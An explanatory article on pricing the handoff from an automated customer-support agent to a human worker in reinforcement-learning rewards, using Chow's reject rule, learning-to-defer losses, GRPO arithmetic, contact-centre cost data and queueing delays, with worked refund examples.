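# Pricing the handoff to a human in the rewards of customer-support agents

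## The handoff as an action with a reward

Companies use automated support agents to answer customers who write or call about a bill, a late parcel or a lost password. Older agents follow scripts, while newer ones run on a large language model, a program that writes text and can operate software tools such as an order database. Most can also pass the conversation to a human worker, which is called a handoff or, at many companies, escalation.

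A handoff takes up a worker's time and makes the customer wait. Failing to hand off can do more harm if the agent gets the problem wrong. Some developers train their agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The balance between the two harms then depends on the score, which assigns a value to the handoff even if nobody deliberately chose one.

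### One conversation as a series of choices

A customer might write that her refund for a returned coffee machine has not arrived. The agent can reply at once with the company's refund rules, ask for her order number, look up the order with a tool (which she does not see), or hand her over to a person. Unless it hands her over, the agent then receives her next message or the order record and chooses again, until the conversation ends.

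Real systems give agents a similar set of actions. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the company T-Tech built to answer questions about a referral programme. It has seven tools for reading customer records and service rules, and it ends each turn with one of four outcomes, including an answer, a clarifying question and a handoff. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an older Microsoft agent with a narrower set of actions. It could start a solution, ask a yes/no question, offer a multiple choice, or give up and ask the customer to rephrase. Customers reached a human only by asking for one, which they could do at any time. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which agents serve simulated shoppers and airline passengers, the handoff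 is a software tool like those for cancelling an order or changing an address.

*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, has a language model identify handoffs using a list of what counts. The list includes a live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, and a promise that a human will get in touch, but not a phone number, an email address or a link to the general help page. Counting handoffs this way can miss some of the cost of human support, because a customer who receives a phone number may well reach a person, and the company pays for that call even though the chat log shows no handoff.

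Researchers describe such a conversation with four terms. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, uses them in the standard way. The *state* is the agent's instructions and every message so far. The *action* is what the agent does next, which in the paper's set-up has three parts, some private reasoning, the reply, and a business decision such as issuing a voucher. A handoff would fit in the third part. The *policy* gives each possible action a probability in each state; for a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights. The *reward* is a number for how well things went, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

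### Contained, resolved, abandoned

Suppose the refund conversation goes badly. The agent looks up the order, sees that the refund went out nine days ago, and tells the customer to allow ten working days. She replies that the bank has since closed the card it went to. The agent repeats that refunds take ten working days, and she closes the chat window.

The conversation counts as *contained* because no human worker took part, so it raises the company's containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human worker. But it was an *abandonment*, not a *resolution*, because she left with the problem unsolved and still has no money. If she telephones two days later and a clerk sorts it out in four minutes, the chat agent's containment rate does not change.

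Containment is easier to measure than resolution because the log records whether a worker joined. To measure resolution, Sajeev and colleagues relied on a survey asking whether the solution had worked, which customers could answer yes or no, or leave blank. A satisfied customer in a hurry might skip it, and so might a furious one. Stoianov and colleagues, who call containment "automation", note that a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one, so they also track repeat contact. That would catch the customer with the closed card if the records link her call to her chat, but it would miss her if she never contacted the company again.

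A handoff is no guarantee of resolution either. Human workers fail too, and some customers leave the queue before anyone picks up.

### How training shifts a policy

Policy-gradient training starts from a model that can already hold a basic conversation. The training program has the agent work through many conversations, either with another language model playing the customer or with records of old cases, and scores the results. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the steps in high-scoring conversations more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable, and repeats the cycle many times. No one labels individual steps as right or wrong, so if the only score comes at the end, a sensible clarifying question in a conversation that later failed becomes less probable along with every other step. This is one reason Gao and colleagues add a second score for each turn.

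Whether a reward counts as high or low depends on the baseline. An earlier method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Responses that score above the average become more probable and those below it less, in proportion to their distance from it (usually after division by the spread of the group's rewards). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting signal as entirely about "the relative value of a completion to its peers from that prompt". The size of the handoff's reward therefore matters only by comparison, and the handoff becomes more frequent if it earns more than the agent's other responses to the same situation do on average.

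Both of the 2026 support agents above learned through GRPO or a variant of it, and the Meituan work includes a small test of how charging for an action affects its use. Gao and colleagues trained a model to settle complaints about food deliveries. The main reward was the satisfaction of a simulated customer, and the costly action was issuing a voucher. With no charge for vouchers, the trained agent issued them in 38.8% of conversations. A fixed charge reduced the rate to 24.6%. When the training program adjusted the charge during training to keep the rate near a ceiling of 30%, the rate ended at 30.8%. Satisfaction, on a scale of one to five, was 2.60, 2.52 and 2.74 respectively, but these differences are hard to rely on because repeated tests of the last agent varied by about 0.1. The voucher rates differed much more. The experiment didn't involve handoffs or real customers, so it supports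 only the claim that a charge on one kind of action changes how often a trained agent takes it.

### Machines that may pass

Two bodies of theory deal with models that are allowed not to answer. *Selective prediction* lets a model decline cases it is likely to get wrong, as when a cheque-reading machine sends smudged cheques to a clerk. The designer measures how many cases the model accepts and how often it is right about those, and usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other, without considering how good the clerk is. In *learning to defer*, the developer trains the model to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human's, based on how well each does on similar cases. A case that the model finds hard is worth passing on only if the human does enough better to justify the expense. A support agent fits this description fairly well, except that it can also ask a question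 first, and the reply may turn a hard case into an easy one.

### What a handoff earns when nobody prices it

An invented example makes the sums concrete. Its figures are illustrative and come from no real company.

- Resolving the customer's problem is worth V = $30 to the company.
- A failure is worth $0. (This is lenient, since a wrong answer can do harm of its own.)
- A handoff costs c = $6, for the worker's time and the customer's wait together.
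- The human worker resolves q = 95% of the cases that arrive.

A handoff is then worth 0.95 × $30 − $6 = $22.50 on average. An answer from the agent is worth $30 if it works and nothing if it fails, so handing off is the better choice when the agent's chance of success is below some threshold.

The most obvious reward the developer could write is $30 when the agent itself resolves the problem and $0 otherwise. A handoff then gets $0, the same as a failure, even though it isn't in the rule. Suppose GRPO samples four continuations of the refund complaint. Two give an answer that works, one gives an answer that fails, and one hands off.

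| Sampled conversation | Only the agent's own resolutions score | Handoff scores its average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, works | $30 | $30 |
| Answer, works | $30 | $30 |
| Answer, fails | $0 | $0 |
| Handoff | $0 | $22.50 |
| Group average | $15 | $20.63 |

The agent's actions are the same in both columns, but the rewards differ. Under the obvious reward, a handoff scores $15 below the average, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes both less frequent. Under the reward in the right-hand column, a handoff scores almost $2 above the average, so training makes it slightly more frequent.

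In a harder case, suppose three of the four sampled conversations end in a wrong answer and the fourth in a handoff. Under the obvious reward all four earn $0, so none differs from the average and the agent learns nothing from them. If the handoff were rewarded at its average worth, it would earn almost $17 more than the group average. The obvious reward therefore discourages handoffs wherever some of the agent's answers work, and doesn't encourage them in the conversations that most need a human. Since the same weights produce the behaviour in both kinds of conversation, the discouragement probably spreads from the easier conversations to the harder ones.

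Suppose a reward credits the agent with the human's expected result, 0.95 × $30 = $28.50, and charges a price P for the handoff, so that handing off earns $28.50 − P. The obvious reward gives a handoff $0, which implies P = $28.50, nearly five times the actual cost of $6. An agent that maximised the obvious reward would keep answering as long as it had any chance of being right. If a developer instead credits the human's resolutions but forgets the $6, P is zero, and the best policy hands off every case in which the agent's chance of success is under 95%.

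The same arithmetic applies to the benchmarks that developers use to test language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a grader that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that grader, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for mistakes, so that at a threshold of 90% a wrong answer loses nine points. They discuss factual questions, not customer service, but a score of zero is if anything harder to defend for a handoff, because somebody usually goes on to solve the problem, while "I don't know" leaves the question open.

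Rewards with this default are already in use. In *τ-bench*, an agent earns 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received all the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. An agent that transfers a customer instead of processing her return therefore earns 0, however well a human would have handled it. If the right outcome is to change nothing and there is nothing to report, an agent that transfers the customer in the first turn earns 1. Yao and colleagues built a test of what an agent can do alone, so this scoring is reasonable there. A developer who used the same score as a training reward would also adopt its default for handoffs.

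An explicit score for the handoff can still give the wrong weight to each kind of error. The check in *SCOPE* passes an agent that hands off when a handoff is warranted, or keeps the case when it isn't, and fails it otherwise. Used as a reward, this check would penalize a needless handoff and a missing one equally. But in the invented example, handing off a case that the agent would have resolved loses $7.50, while keeping a case that it would have failed loses $22.50.

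The developer has to supply the number in any case, because no human worker takes over after a handoff in this kind of training, and what one would have achieved has to be assumed. Stoianov and colleagues trained their agent on 4,270 past conversations, and their reward includes checks that limit what the agent can earn from an inappropriate outcome without text, such as a needless handoff. The obvious reward also rests on an assumption about the worker, and a poor one. With V at $30 and c at $6, a handoff is worth $0 only if the human resolves one case in five.

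## Theory: when handing off beats answering

A 1970 rule gives the exact chance of success below which an agent should hand off, and later work on learning to defer extends the rule to human workers who sometimes fail.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best policy for a pattern-recognition machine that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate the problem with a penalty for a wrong answer, a fixed penalty for a rejection, and none for a right answer. The best policy is then to reject whenever the average penalty for answering would be higher than the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its best guess has a better than 80% chance of being right.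 *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figures to show that the machine doesn't need a precise probability. It should answer whether the chance is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.80.

For a support agent, replace the rejection with a handoff, and suppose for now that the human always succeeds. A handoff is then worth V − c, the value of a resolution minus the handoff cost. An answer that works with probability p is worth pV. Handing off is better when pV < V − c, which rearranges to

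p < 1 − c/V.

With the refund example's V = $30 and c = $6, the deferral threshold is 0.80.

Real workers fail too. If the human resolves a share q of the cases, a handoff is worth qV − c and the condition becomes

p < q − c/V.

With q = 0.95, the threshold drops to 0.75. An agent with a 70% chance of solving the problem should still hand it over, because answering is worth $21 and handing off is worth $22.50. Mistakes cost less near the threshold. Answering anyway loses $1.50 in this case, but $13.50 when the chance of success is 30%.

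The threshold depends on the human's ability as much as on the agent's. Suppose the support team solves an obscure bank rejection only half the time. The threshold is then 0.30, so an agent with a 40% chance of solving it should keep the case even though it will probably fail. Chow's rule can account for this if the cost of rejection varies from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The human's failures then become part of that cost. In the refund example, a handoff costs 0.20 of a resolution in labour and waiting (the next section breaks this figure down) and 0.05 in human failures, so the threshold is again 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

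Some companies would rather not put a cost on a handoff. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives, in which a designer either sets a maximum error rate for the answered cases and has the machine answer as many as possible within it, or sets a minimum share of cases to answer and has the machine make as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as an explicit cost, in which the machine hands off every case whose risk exceeds some threshold (cases exactly on the threshold may need a random choice). A company that requires its agent to handle at least 70% of conversations itself has therefore implicitly set both a threshold and a cost for handoffs.

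The proof assumes that it makes no difference who takes the rejected cases. When humans take them, ranking cases by the agent's risk alone can select the wrong ones. For example, if the agent and the human both have a 50% chance of success on one case, a handoff gains nothing. If the agent has a 70% chance on another case and the human a 100% chance, a handoff gains 30 percentage points. Ranking by risk would still hand off the first case before the second, because the agent is more likely to fail on it.

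### Training a model to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that can either choose a label or pass the case to a human. Their training data contain the right label for each case and the label that the human chose. The *system loss* is the sum of the classifier's losses on the cases it keeps and the human's losses on the deferred cases. In the simplest version, a wrong label adds 1 to the loss, whoever chose it, so the average loss is the error rate of the classifier and human together. The best policy is then to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The human may also have information that the classifier lacks; a clerk, for example, may be able to open the payment records.

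If each deferral carries a fee c, measured in units of one error, the best system defers only when the human's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least c (*When More Experts Hurt*, 2026). In the refund example, this means deferring only when 0.95 − p ≥ 0.20, or p ≤ 0.75, the same threshold as before.

Training can't easily minimise the system loss directly. The loss jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change in the model's weights usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "defer" as an extra label. A classifier with K labels gets K + 1 outputs, each with a penalty on each training case, and learns to choose the one with the lowest penalty. This turns deferral into *cost-sensitive learning*, a standard problem in which some mistakes are penalised more than others.

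They then replace the system loss with a smooth substitute, or *surrogate loss*. The network gives each option a share s, and the shares add up to 1. On a single training case the surrogate is

loss = −log s(right label) − [human was right] × log s(defer),

where the bracket equals 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The label term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for training classifiers, and it shrinks as the right label's share grows. The defer term shrinks as the share for deferring grows, but it only counts on cases that the human got right. On a case that the human got wrong, the network can only reduce its loss by learning the label. On a case that the human got right, it can gain from either option, but any share it gives to one is unavailable to the other.

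Mozannar and Sontag show that, averaged over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + q and the share for deferring is q divided by 1 + q. If the most likely label has a probability of 0.60 and the human is right 95% of the time (q = 0.95), the shares are 0.31 and 0.49, so the model defers. Because all the shares have the same denominator, deferring gets the largest share exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the best label. The surrogate is therefore *consistent* (or Bayes-consistent), which means that minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system loss.

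A developer could instead train one model to classify and another to predict the human's errors, then compare their confidence. That approach is also consistent, but it can need more data. Mozannar and Sontag compared it with their own method on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who knew five categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their method reached 70.12% accuracy and comparing confidences reached 62.33%. In recognising offensive tweets, with one of their simulated experts, the two methods were much closer, at 92.91% and 92.42%.

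### Repairs to the loss

The consistency guarantee assumes a model that can represent any function, which real models can't. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed cases in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together make no errors, and showed that the earlier methods miss this solution. The 2020 surrogate still penalises the model for getting the label wrong on cases it defers, so a model with limited capacity uses some of it on cases the human will handle anyway.

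Their replacement puts both shares inside one logarithm:

loss = −2 log( s(right label) + [human was right] × s(defer) ).

When the human was right, giving a share to the correct label or to deferral reduces the loss equally, so the model can ignore the label and defer. This replacement surrogate is *realizable-consistent*, which means that if some classifier and deferral rule of the chosen model type together make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The proof covers linear models and common neural networks. In a noisier simulation with 1,000 training points, where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, the replacement had an error of 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the 2020 surrogate and 11.2% for a slow exact optimiser. On real datasets, the replacement was competitive with the best existing method on each task but did not consistently beat it.

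Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether the replacement was also Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is. They also found surrogates that keep both properties under general costs, such as the human's errors plus a fee. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the work to several experts, each with a separate cost.

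The fee had also caused a problem in Mozannar and Sontag's general formula, which weights each option by how far its loss falls below the highest loss. Suppose the fee is 0.2 and the human was wrong. Deferring then has a loss of 1.2, a wrong label 1 and the right label 0, so the right label gets a weight of 1.2 and each wrong label 0.2. With ten labels, the nine wrong ones have a combined weight of 1.8, more than the right one. *When More Experts Hurt* describes this effect as a form of label smoothing that leads the classifier to underfit, or learn its own task less well than it could. The effect grows with the number of labels.

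*Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan et al., 2022) avoids the problem by training the classifier first and then fitting a separate function that defers when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the expert's cost. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also abandons the shared set of outputs, and describes another defect of the 2020 surrogate. If the network assigns deferral a share s, the human's implied accuracy is s/(1 − s), so a share of 0.6 implies that the human is right 150% of the time. A developer who wants to subtract a fee from the human's accuracy can't use such a number.

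A support department usually has more than one kind of worker. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds each expert's known fee to that expert's expected error, along with a fee for any extra information the expert receives, and chooses the lowest total. In the refund example, a general clerk who resolves half of some kind of case for $6 is worth $9, while a specialist who resolves 90% for $12 is worth $15. The handoff should then go to the specialist, and the agent's own answer has to be worth more than $15 to be the better choice.

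### The rule as a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a surrogate, because policy-gradient training works from sampled conversations and their scores, however abruptly the scores change. The developer does need to choose the scores. Let a resolution by the agent earn 1, a handoff h, and a failure −w. An answer then earns p − (1 − p)w on average, and handing off is better when

p < (h + w)/(1 + w).

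If h and w are both zero, as in the obvious reward from the previous section, the condition is p < 0, so handing off is never better. In the refund example, w = 0 and h = $22.50 / $30 = 0.75. Each extra dollar in the handoff price lowers both h and the threshold by about 3.3 percentage points.

| Reward | h | w | Hand off when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own resolutions score | 0 | 0 | 0 (never) |
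| The refund example | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Handoffs score zero, failures cost three points | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| As in the refund example, but each failure does $30 of harm | 0.70 | 1 | 0.85 |

In the last row, a failure by either the agent or the human costs the company $30 on top of the lost resolution. That makes a handoff worth slightly less, so h falls from 0.75 to 0.70. But the threshold rises to 0.85, because the agent fails more often than the human in the cases where the choice matters. The fall in h alone would suggest a lower threshold.

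The two rewards with a threshold of 0.75 are the same reward on different scales. Multiplying each score in the refund example by four and subtracting three gives 1 for a resolution, 0 for a handoff and −3 for a failure. Kalai and colleagues' nine-point deduction at a 90% threshold comes from the same formula. GRPO in its usual form cancels the change of scale, so both versions train the agent identically if the reward has no other terms. Adding another term, such as a 0.1 bonus for politeness, makes training differ, because the bonus counts for a quarter as much on the larger scale.

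Using a single value of h also assumes that human workers are equally good at every kind of problem. An agent trained with h = 0.75 throughout will learn to hand off obscure bank rejections, even though the team solves them half the time and h should be 0.30. The developer can fix this by setting h separately for each kind of problem, if the company knows how often its workers resolve each kind.

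### What GRPO does with the price

Suppose GRPO samples n responses to the same situation and one of them is a handoff. If the other responses earn m on average, the handoff's distance from the group average is

(n − 1)/n × (h − m).

GRPO therefore reinforces the handoff exactly when h is greater than m.

If the other responses are all answers, m averages p − (1 − p)w over many groups, so the handoff breaks even at the same threshold as in the formula above. In a single group, m can differ from this average. With h = 0.75, w = 0 and a 60% chance that an answer succeeds, a handoff is clearly the better choice. But in a group of eight with one handoff, there is about a 16% chance that at least six of the seven answers succeed, and training then makes the handoff less probable. These errors partly cancel over many groups.

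The price has no effect if the group contains no handoff. An agent that hands off in 2% of its samples will produce none in about 85% of groups of eight. Those groups change the probability of a handoff only as a side effect of changes to the other responses, and if all eight answers fail, they don't change it at all. An agent that rarely hands off at the start of training may therefore be slow to respond to a correct price. A developer can reduce the problem by first training the agent on example conversations that end in a handoff.

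Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards also introduces a bias. If seven answers work and the eighth response is a handoff, the handoff lands about 2.6 spreads below the average whether h is 0.75 or 0, because the spread shrinks along with the gap. A needless handoff in an easy case, which wastes only $7.50, is therefore penalized as heavily as a complete failure. For groups of eight with one handoff and h = 0.75, the average push on the handoff changes sign at p ≈ 0.67, instead of at 0.75 as it does without the division. In the refund example, this is equivalent to raising the handoff price from $6 to about $8.40.

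### A price in training or a threshold in service

The developer can also leave the handoff decision until the agent is in use, when a separate program estimates the agent's chance of success in each conversation and hands off if the estimate falls below a threshold. Mozannar and colleagues vary such a threshold on trained models to see how accuracy changes with the share of cases the classifier keeps. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also applies a threshold to a trained score, so a company can change the deferral rate without retraining.

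Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, apply the idea during a longer task. A small, cheap language model starts the task, while a program checks for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and stalled progress, and can transfer the task once, permanently, to a larger model. The program's score multiplies the estimated chance that the larger model would succeed by the estimated chance that the accumulated trouble now justifies a switch. The score is therefore low when there is little trouble or when the larger model would probably fail too. The score is trained without regard to the larger model's cost, which the developer considers only when choosing the threshold on a separate set of tasks. In a simulation with nearly equal spending, the method succeeded on 73.5% of tasks and the best alternative on 66.1%. These figures are weak evidence about human handoffs because the recipient was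 another model, but separating the score from cost would work for both.

The separation is convenient when the handoff cost changes. If a long Monday queue raises c from $6 to $12, the deferral threshold should drop from 0.75 to 0.55. A company that applies the threshold at deployment only has to change that number. If the handoff cost were built into the reward instead, the company would have to retrain the agent, unless it had trained the agent from the start to take the current cost as an input.

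In deployment, however, how well a threshold works depends on the quality of the agent's probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. For example, if an agent overestimates its chance of success on billing disputes by 15 points, a threshold of 0.75 will let it answer disputes where its true chance is as low as 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.90 for billing alone would correct this if the overestimate is constant.

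A handoff price in the reward needs no explicit estimate, since training compares the rewards that the agent's actions received. The price also affects the rest of the conversation. The agent might learn to collect the order number before handing off, if doing so improves the human's result and the reward counts that improvement. It can't learn this from a threshold applied after training. But nobody can read the resulting threshold from the model's weights, so the company has to measure it by testing the agent on cases of known difficulty.

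Some systems might use both. If the program can only veto handoffs that the agent requests, the lower threshold applies. For example, an agent trained with a correct price of $6 will still have to keep a case with a 60% chance of success if the program blocks handoffs whenever that chance is above 50%. If the program can only add handoffs, the higher threshold applies.

### What does not carry over to support

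The surrogate losses assume a fixed list of labels with one right choice. Replies to the refund complaint don't come from such a list, and two differently worded replies may both solve the problem. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) adapts deferral to text by deciding separately for each token (a word or word fragment) whether to defer. That could suit a small model that consults a larger one, but a clerk can't usefully supply single words of a reply. The threshold rule still applies, because it needs only the chance of a resolution and not a label. The consistency theorems concern particular surrogates, so they don't carry over to GRPO.

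A support agent can also ask a question, which changes what p should mean. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of solving the refund problem now. Asking whether the card is still open would split the cases evenly into easy ones with a 95% chance and hard ones with a 25% chance. The agent could answer the easy cases and hand off the hard ones, for an average of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85. That beats both an immediate handoff at 0.75 and an immediate answer at 0.60. The question is worth asking if the delay and annoyance cost less than $3. An agent that compared only its present 60% with the threshold would hand off too early. It should compare handing off now with the best way of continuing, which may include handing off later.

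The most practical difficulty is missing data. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate requires data on whether the human was right in every training case, but a support log shows the human's result only for conversations that the agent handed off. Lei and Huang could run both of their models on every training task because both are software. A company can't ask clerks to redo every conversation that the agent has finished, and it would be even harder to do so with the same customer in the same mood.

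Mozannar and Sontag tested a version with limited human data. They had human labels for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000, so they trained a model to predict where the human would err and used its predictions for the unlabeled images. The combined system was right 96.29% of the time, against 95.09% for the comparison of confidences. But the images with human labels were a random sample. Conversations that an agent hands off are probably harder than those it keeps, so the workers' success rate on them may understate their success rate on the rest. An error in q moves the threshold by the same amount, so a company that measures 85% when the true figure for borderline cases is 95% will set the threshold at 0.65 instead of 0.75.

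Montreuil and colleagues address a related gap, in which the training records show the effect of paid information only when someone bought it. They weight each observed record by the inverse of its chance of being observed, so a record with a 50% chance counts twice. This removes the bias if the chances are known, are never zero, and don't depend on the outcome in ways the inputs don't capture, but it makes the estimates noisier. The same method would work for handoffs if the company handed off a small random share of the conversations its agent would have kept. In the refund example, each such handoff loses at most $7.50. Handing off a random 2% of 10,000 kept conversations would therefore cost at most $1,500 and yield 200 human results, enough to estimate an overall q near 95% to within about three percentage points.

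## Theory: what a handoff costs

The deferral threshold in the refund example depends on a handoff cost of $6. A company estimating its own figure has to add up the worker's time, the customer's wait, the effort of explaining the problem again, and the delay to everyone else in the queue. With a worker's time at $25 an hour and customers' time at $10, the $6 could break down like this:

| Part | Time | Cost |
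|---|---|---|
| Worker deals with the case | 6 minutes | $2.50 |
| Customer explains the problem again | 3 minutes | $0.50 |
| Customer waits for the worker | 6 minutes | $1.00 |
| Other customers wait longer | 12 minutes in total | $2.00 |

Only the $2.50 appears in the company's accounts. Customers bear the rest, and the company notices it later, if at all, when some of them leave.

### What companies pay for a contact

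The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median wage of customer service representatives at $21.53 an hour in May 2025, or about 36 cents a minute. The average service call lasted about seven minutes in 2024, according to ContactBabel's *The 2025 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2025), a vendor-sponsored industry survey. At the median wage, seven minutes cost about $2.50. But workers in the survey spent only 49.6% of their time talking to callers. They spent the rest wrapping up after calls (13.7%), waiting for the next call (12.2%), and on paperwork, emails and training. Spreading the whole wage over the calls roughly doubles the cost of each one, to about $5.10.

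Companies report higher costs than that. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), which surveyed 207 US organizations, gives $7.20 for an average inbound call. That is 23% more than a web chat and 47% more than an email, which implies about $5.85 for a chat and $4.90 for an email. The 2024 edition gave $6.91 for a call. The $2 or so beyond wages presumably pays for benefits, supervisors, software and premises.

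The average cost of a call can understate or overstate the cost of a handoff. Handoffs probably take longer than the average call, because the automated agent has kept the easy cases. But the company pays its workers the same today whether or not one more customer arrives, so in the short run an extra handoff only adds delay. Over several months, the company hires to match the volume, and handoffs then add to the wage bill. If the company uses an outside call centre that charges per contact, each handoff adds to its costs immediately.

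The research company Gartner (2026) forecasts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore human workers cost. It cites rising data-centre costs, AI vendors' shift from subsidised growth to profit, and harder cases that consume more tokens. Call Centre Helper's *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback* points out that the forecast contradicts many of Gartner's earlier predictions. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, adds that companies pay for much more than the model, including governance controls and the software that connects the parts.

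Only costs the company can still avoid should affect the handoff decision, so money already spent on the conversation doesn't count. If the whole $3 still lay ahead when the agent chose between answering and handing off, answering would be worth $3 less and the threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.85. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a model of when first-line staff should pass customers to an expert, treats a chatbot's costs as fixed development costs, so one more reply costs nothing. Gartner's point about tokens suggests that this assumption will become less accurate as cases get harder.

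### What the customer pays

ContactBabel's 2026 guide reports an average wait of 74 seconds for an answer. If a customer's time is worth $10 an hour, that wait costs only 21 cents. Waiting costs much more when it makes customers give up. In 2024, when the average wait was 99 seconds, 8.9% of callers hung up before anyone answered. If the same share of handed-off customers left for good, the human's success rate in the refund example would drop from 95% to about 87%, which would cost roughly $2.50 per handoff and lower the threshold to about 0.67. The true loss is probably smaller because some callers who hang up try again later.

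Customers also dislike transfers because they often have to repeat the details to someone new, according to an article from the contact-centre organisation ICMI. The agent can reduce this repetition by passing on a good summary. The article also mentions that a transfer between human workers frees the first worker to help someone else. An automated agent can talk to many customers at once, so handing one of them over frees almost no capacity.

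### One more attempt

The threshold of 0.75 applies when the agent either answers or hands off, and a failed answer ends the conversation. Often, though, the customer replies that the answer didn't work, and the agent can still hand her over. The agent then chooses between handing off now and trying once more first.

Handing off now is worth qV − c, or $22.50. Suppose one more attempt costs the customer k in time and annoyance and succeeds with chance s, and the agent hands off if it fails. This is worth

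sV + (1 − s)(qV − c) − k.

Trying again is better when

s > k / (V − qV + c) = k / $7.50.

The company saves $7.50 if the attempt makes the handoff unnecessary, which is the $6 handoff cost plus the $1.50 it would have lost on average through the human's failures. If k is $0.75, or four and a half minutes of the customer's time at $10 an hour, the attempt is worth making when it has more than a 10% chance of success.

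A reward that omits the customer's time sets k to zero, so any positive chance of success justifies another attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 20 attempts on average and uses $15 of the customer's time to save $7.50. Without k in the reward, this agent still scores better than one that hands off. Charging $0.75 for each attempt would correct the incentive.

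The rule also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and that the customer stays, and neither assumption is safe. If 10% of customers leave after a failed attempt, the required chance of success rises from 10% to 31%, because each departure loses a handoff worth $22.50. If nobody leaves but a failed attempt does $3 of damage, for instance by cancelling the wrong order, the required chance rises to 36%. Finding out whether customers tolerate late handoffs requires live data, and Alibaba has some.

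The agent must also be able to detect that it has failed. If the customer accepts a wrong answer and closes the window, no handoff follows, and the 0.75 threshold applies after all.

### How one handoff delays other customers

The standard single-server queue shows why the last line of the cost table can dwarf the others. Suppose one worker takes handoffs in the order they arrive. Customers arrive at random, λ an hour on average. The worker can finish μ = 10 an hour, and the service times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. A customer's average wait before service is

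λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours.

Each extra handoff lengthens the wait of the customers behind it. The total delay to others is the number of customers arriving per hour times the rate at which their average wait rises with λ, which works out as

λ / (μ − λ)² hours.

This is 0.2 hours with 5 arrivals an hour and 2 hours with 8. The other columns below use the prices from the start of the section, with $3 for the worker's time and the repeated explanation.

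| Arrivals per hour | Customer's own wait | Total delay to others | Handoff cost | Deferral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 min | 2 min | $3.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 6 min | 12 min | $6.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 min | 47 min | $13.11 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 24 min | 120 min | $27.00 | 0.05 |

A fixed handoff price of $6 is therefore too high on a quiet morning and far too low at a busy lunchtime. Gartner expects new rules on access to a person to raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. With the same worker, a 30% rise from 5 to 6.5 arrivals an hour would increase the delay each handoff causes from 12 minutes to 32.

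The hourly average is a crude guide because the queue varies within the hour, so a company that can see its queue should use the current length instead. With n customers already waiting or being served, an extra handoff delays later arrivals by a total of (n + 1)λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours. At 8 arrivals an hour, the total delay is 24 minutes if the worker is free. The handoff then costs $7, not $27, and the threshold is 0.72.

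The cost of a handoff also depends on team size. Ten such workers sharing one queue with 80 arrivals an hour are as busy as the single worker with 8, but the average wait is only 74 seconds because all ten are rarely stuck on long cases at once. An extra handoff delays others by about 10 minutes and costs $4.90. But even for this team, at 95 arrivals an hour the delay to others rises to about 3.8 hours and the cost to about $42, more than the resolution is worth. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes this sharp rise near full capacity as a central finding of queueing research.

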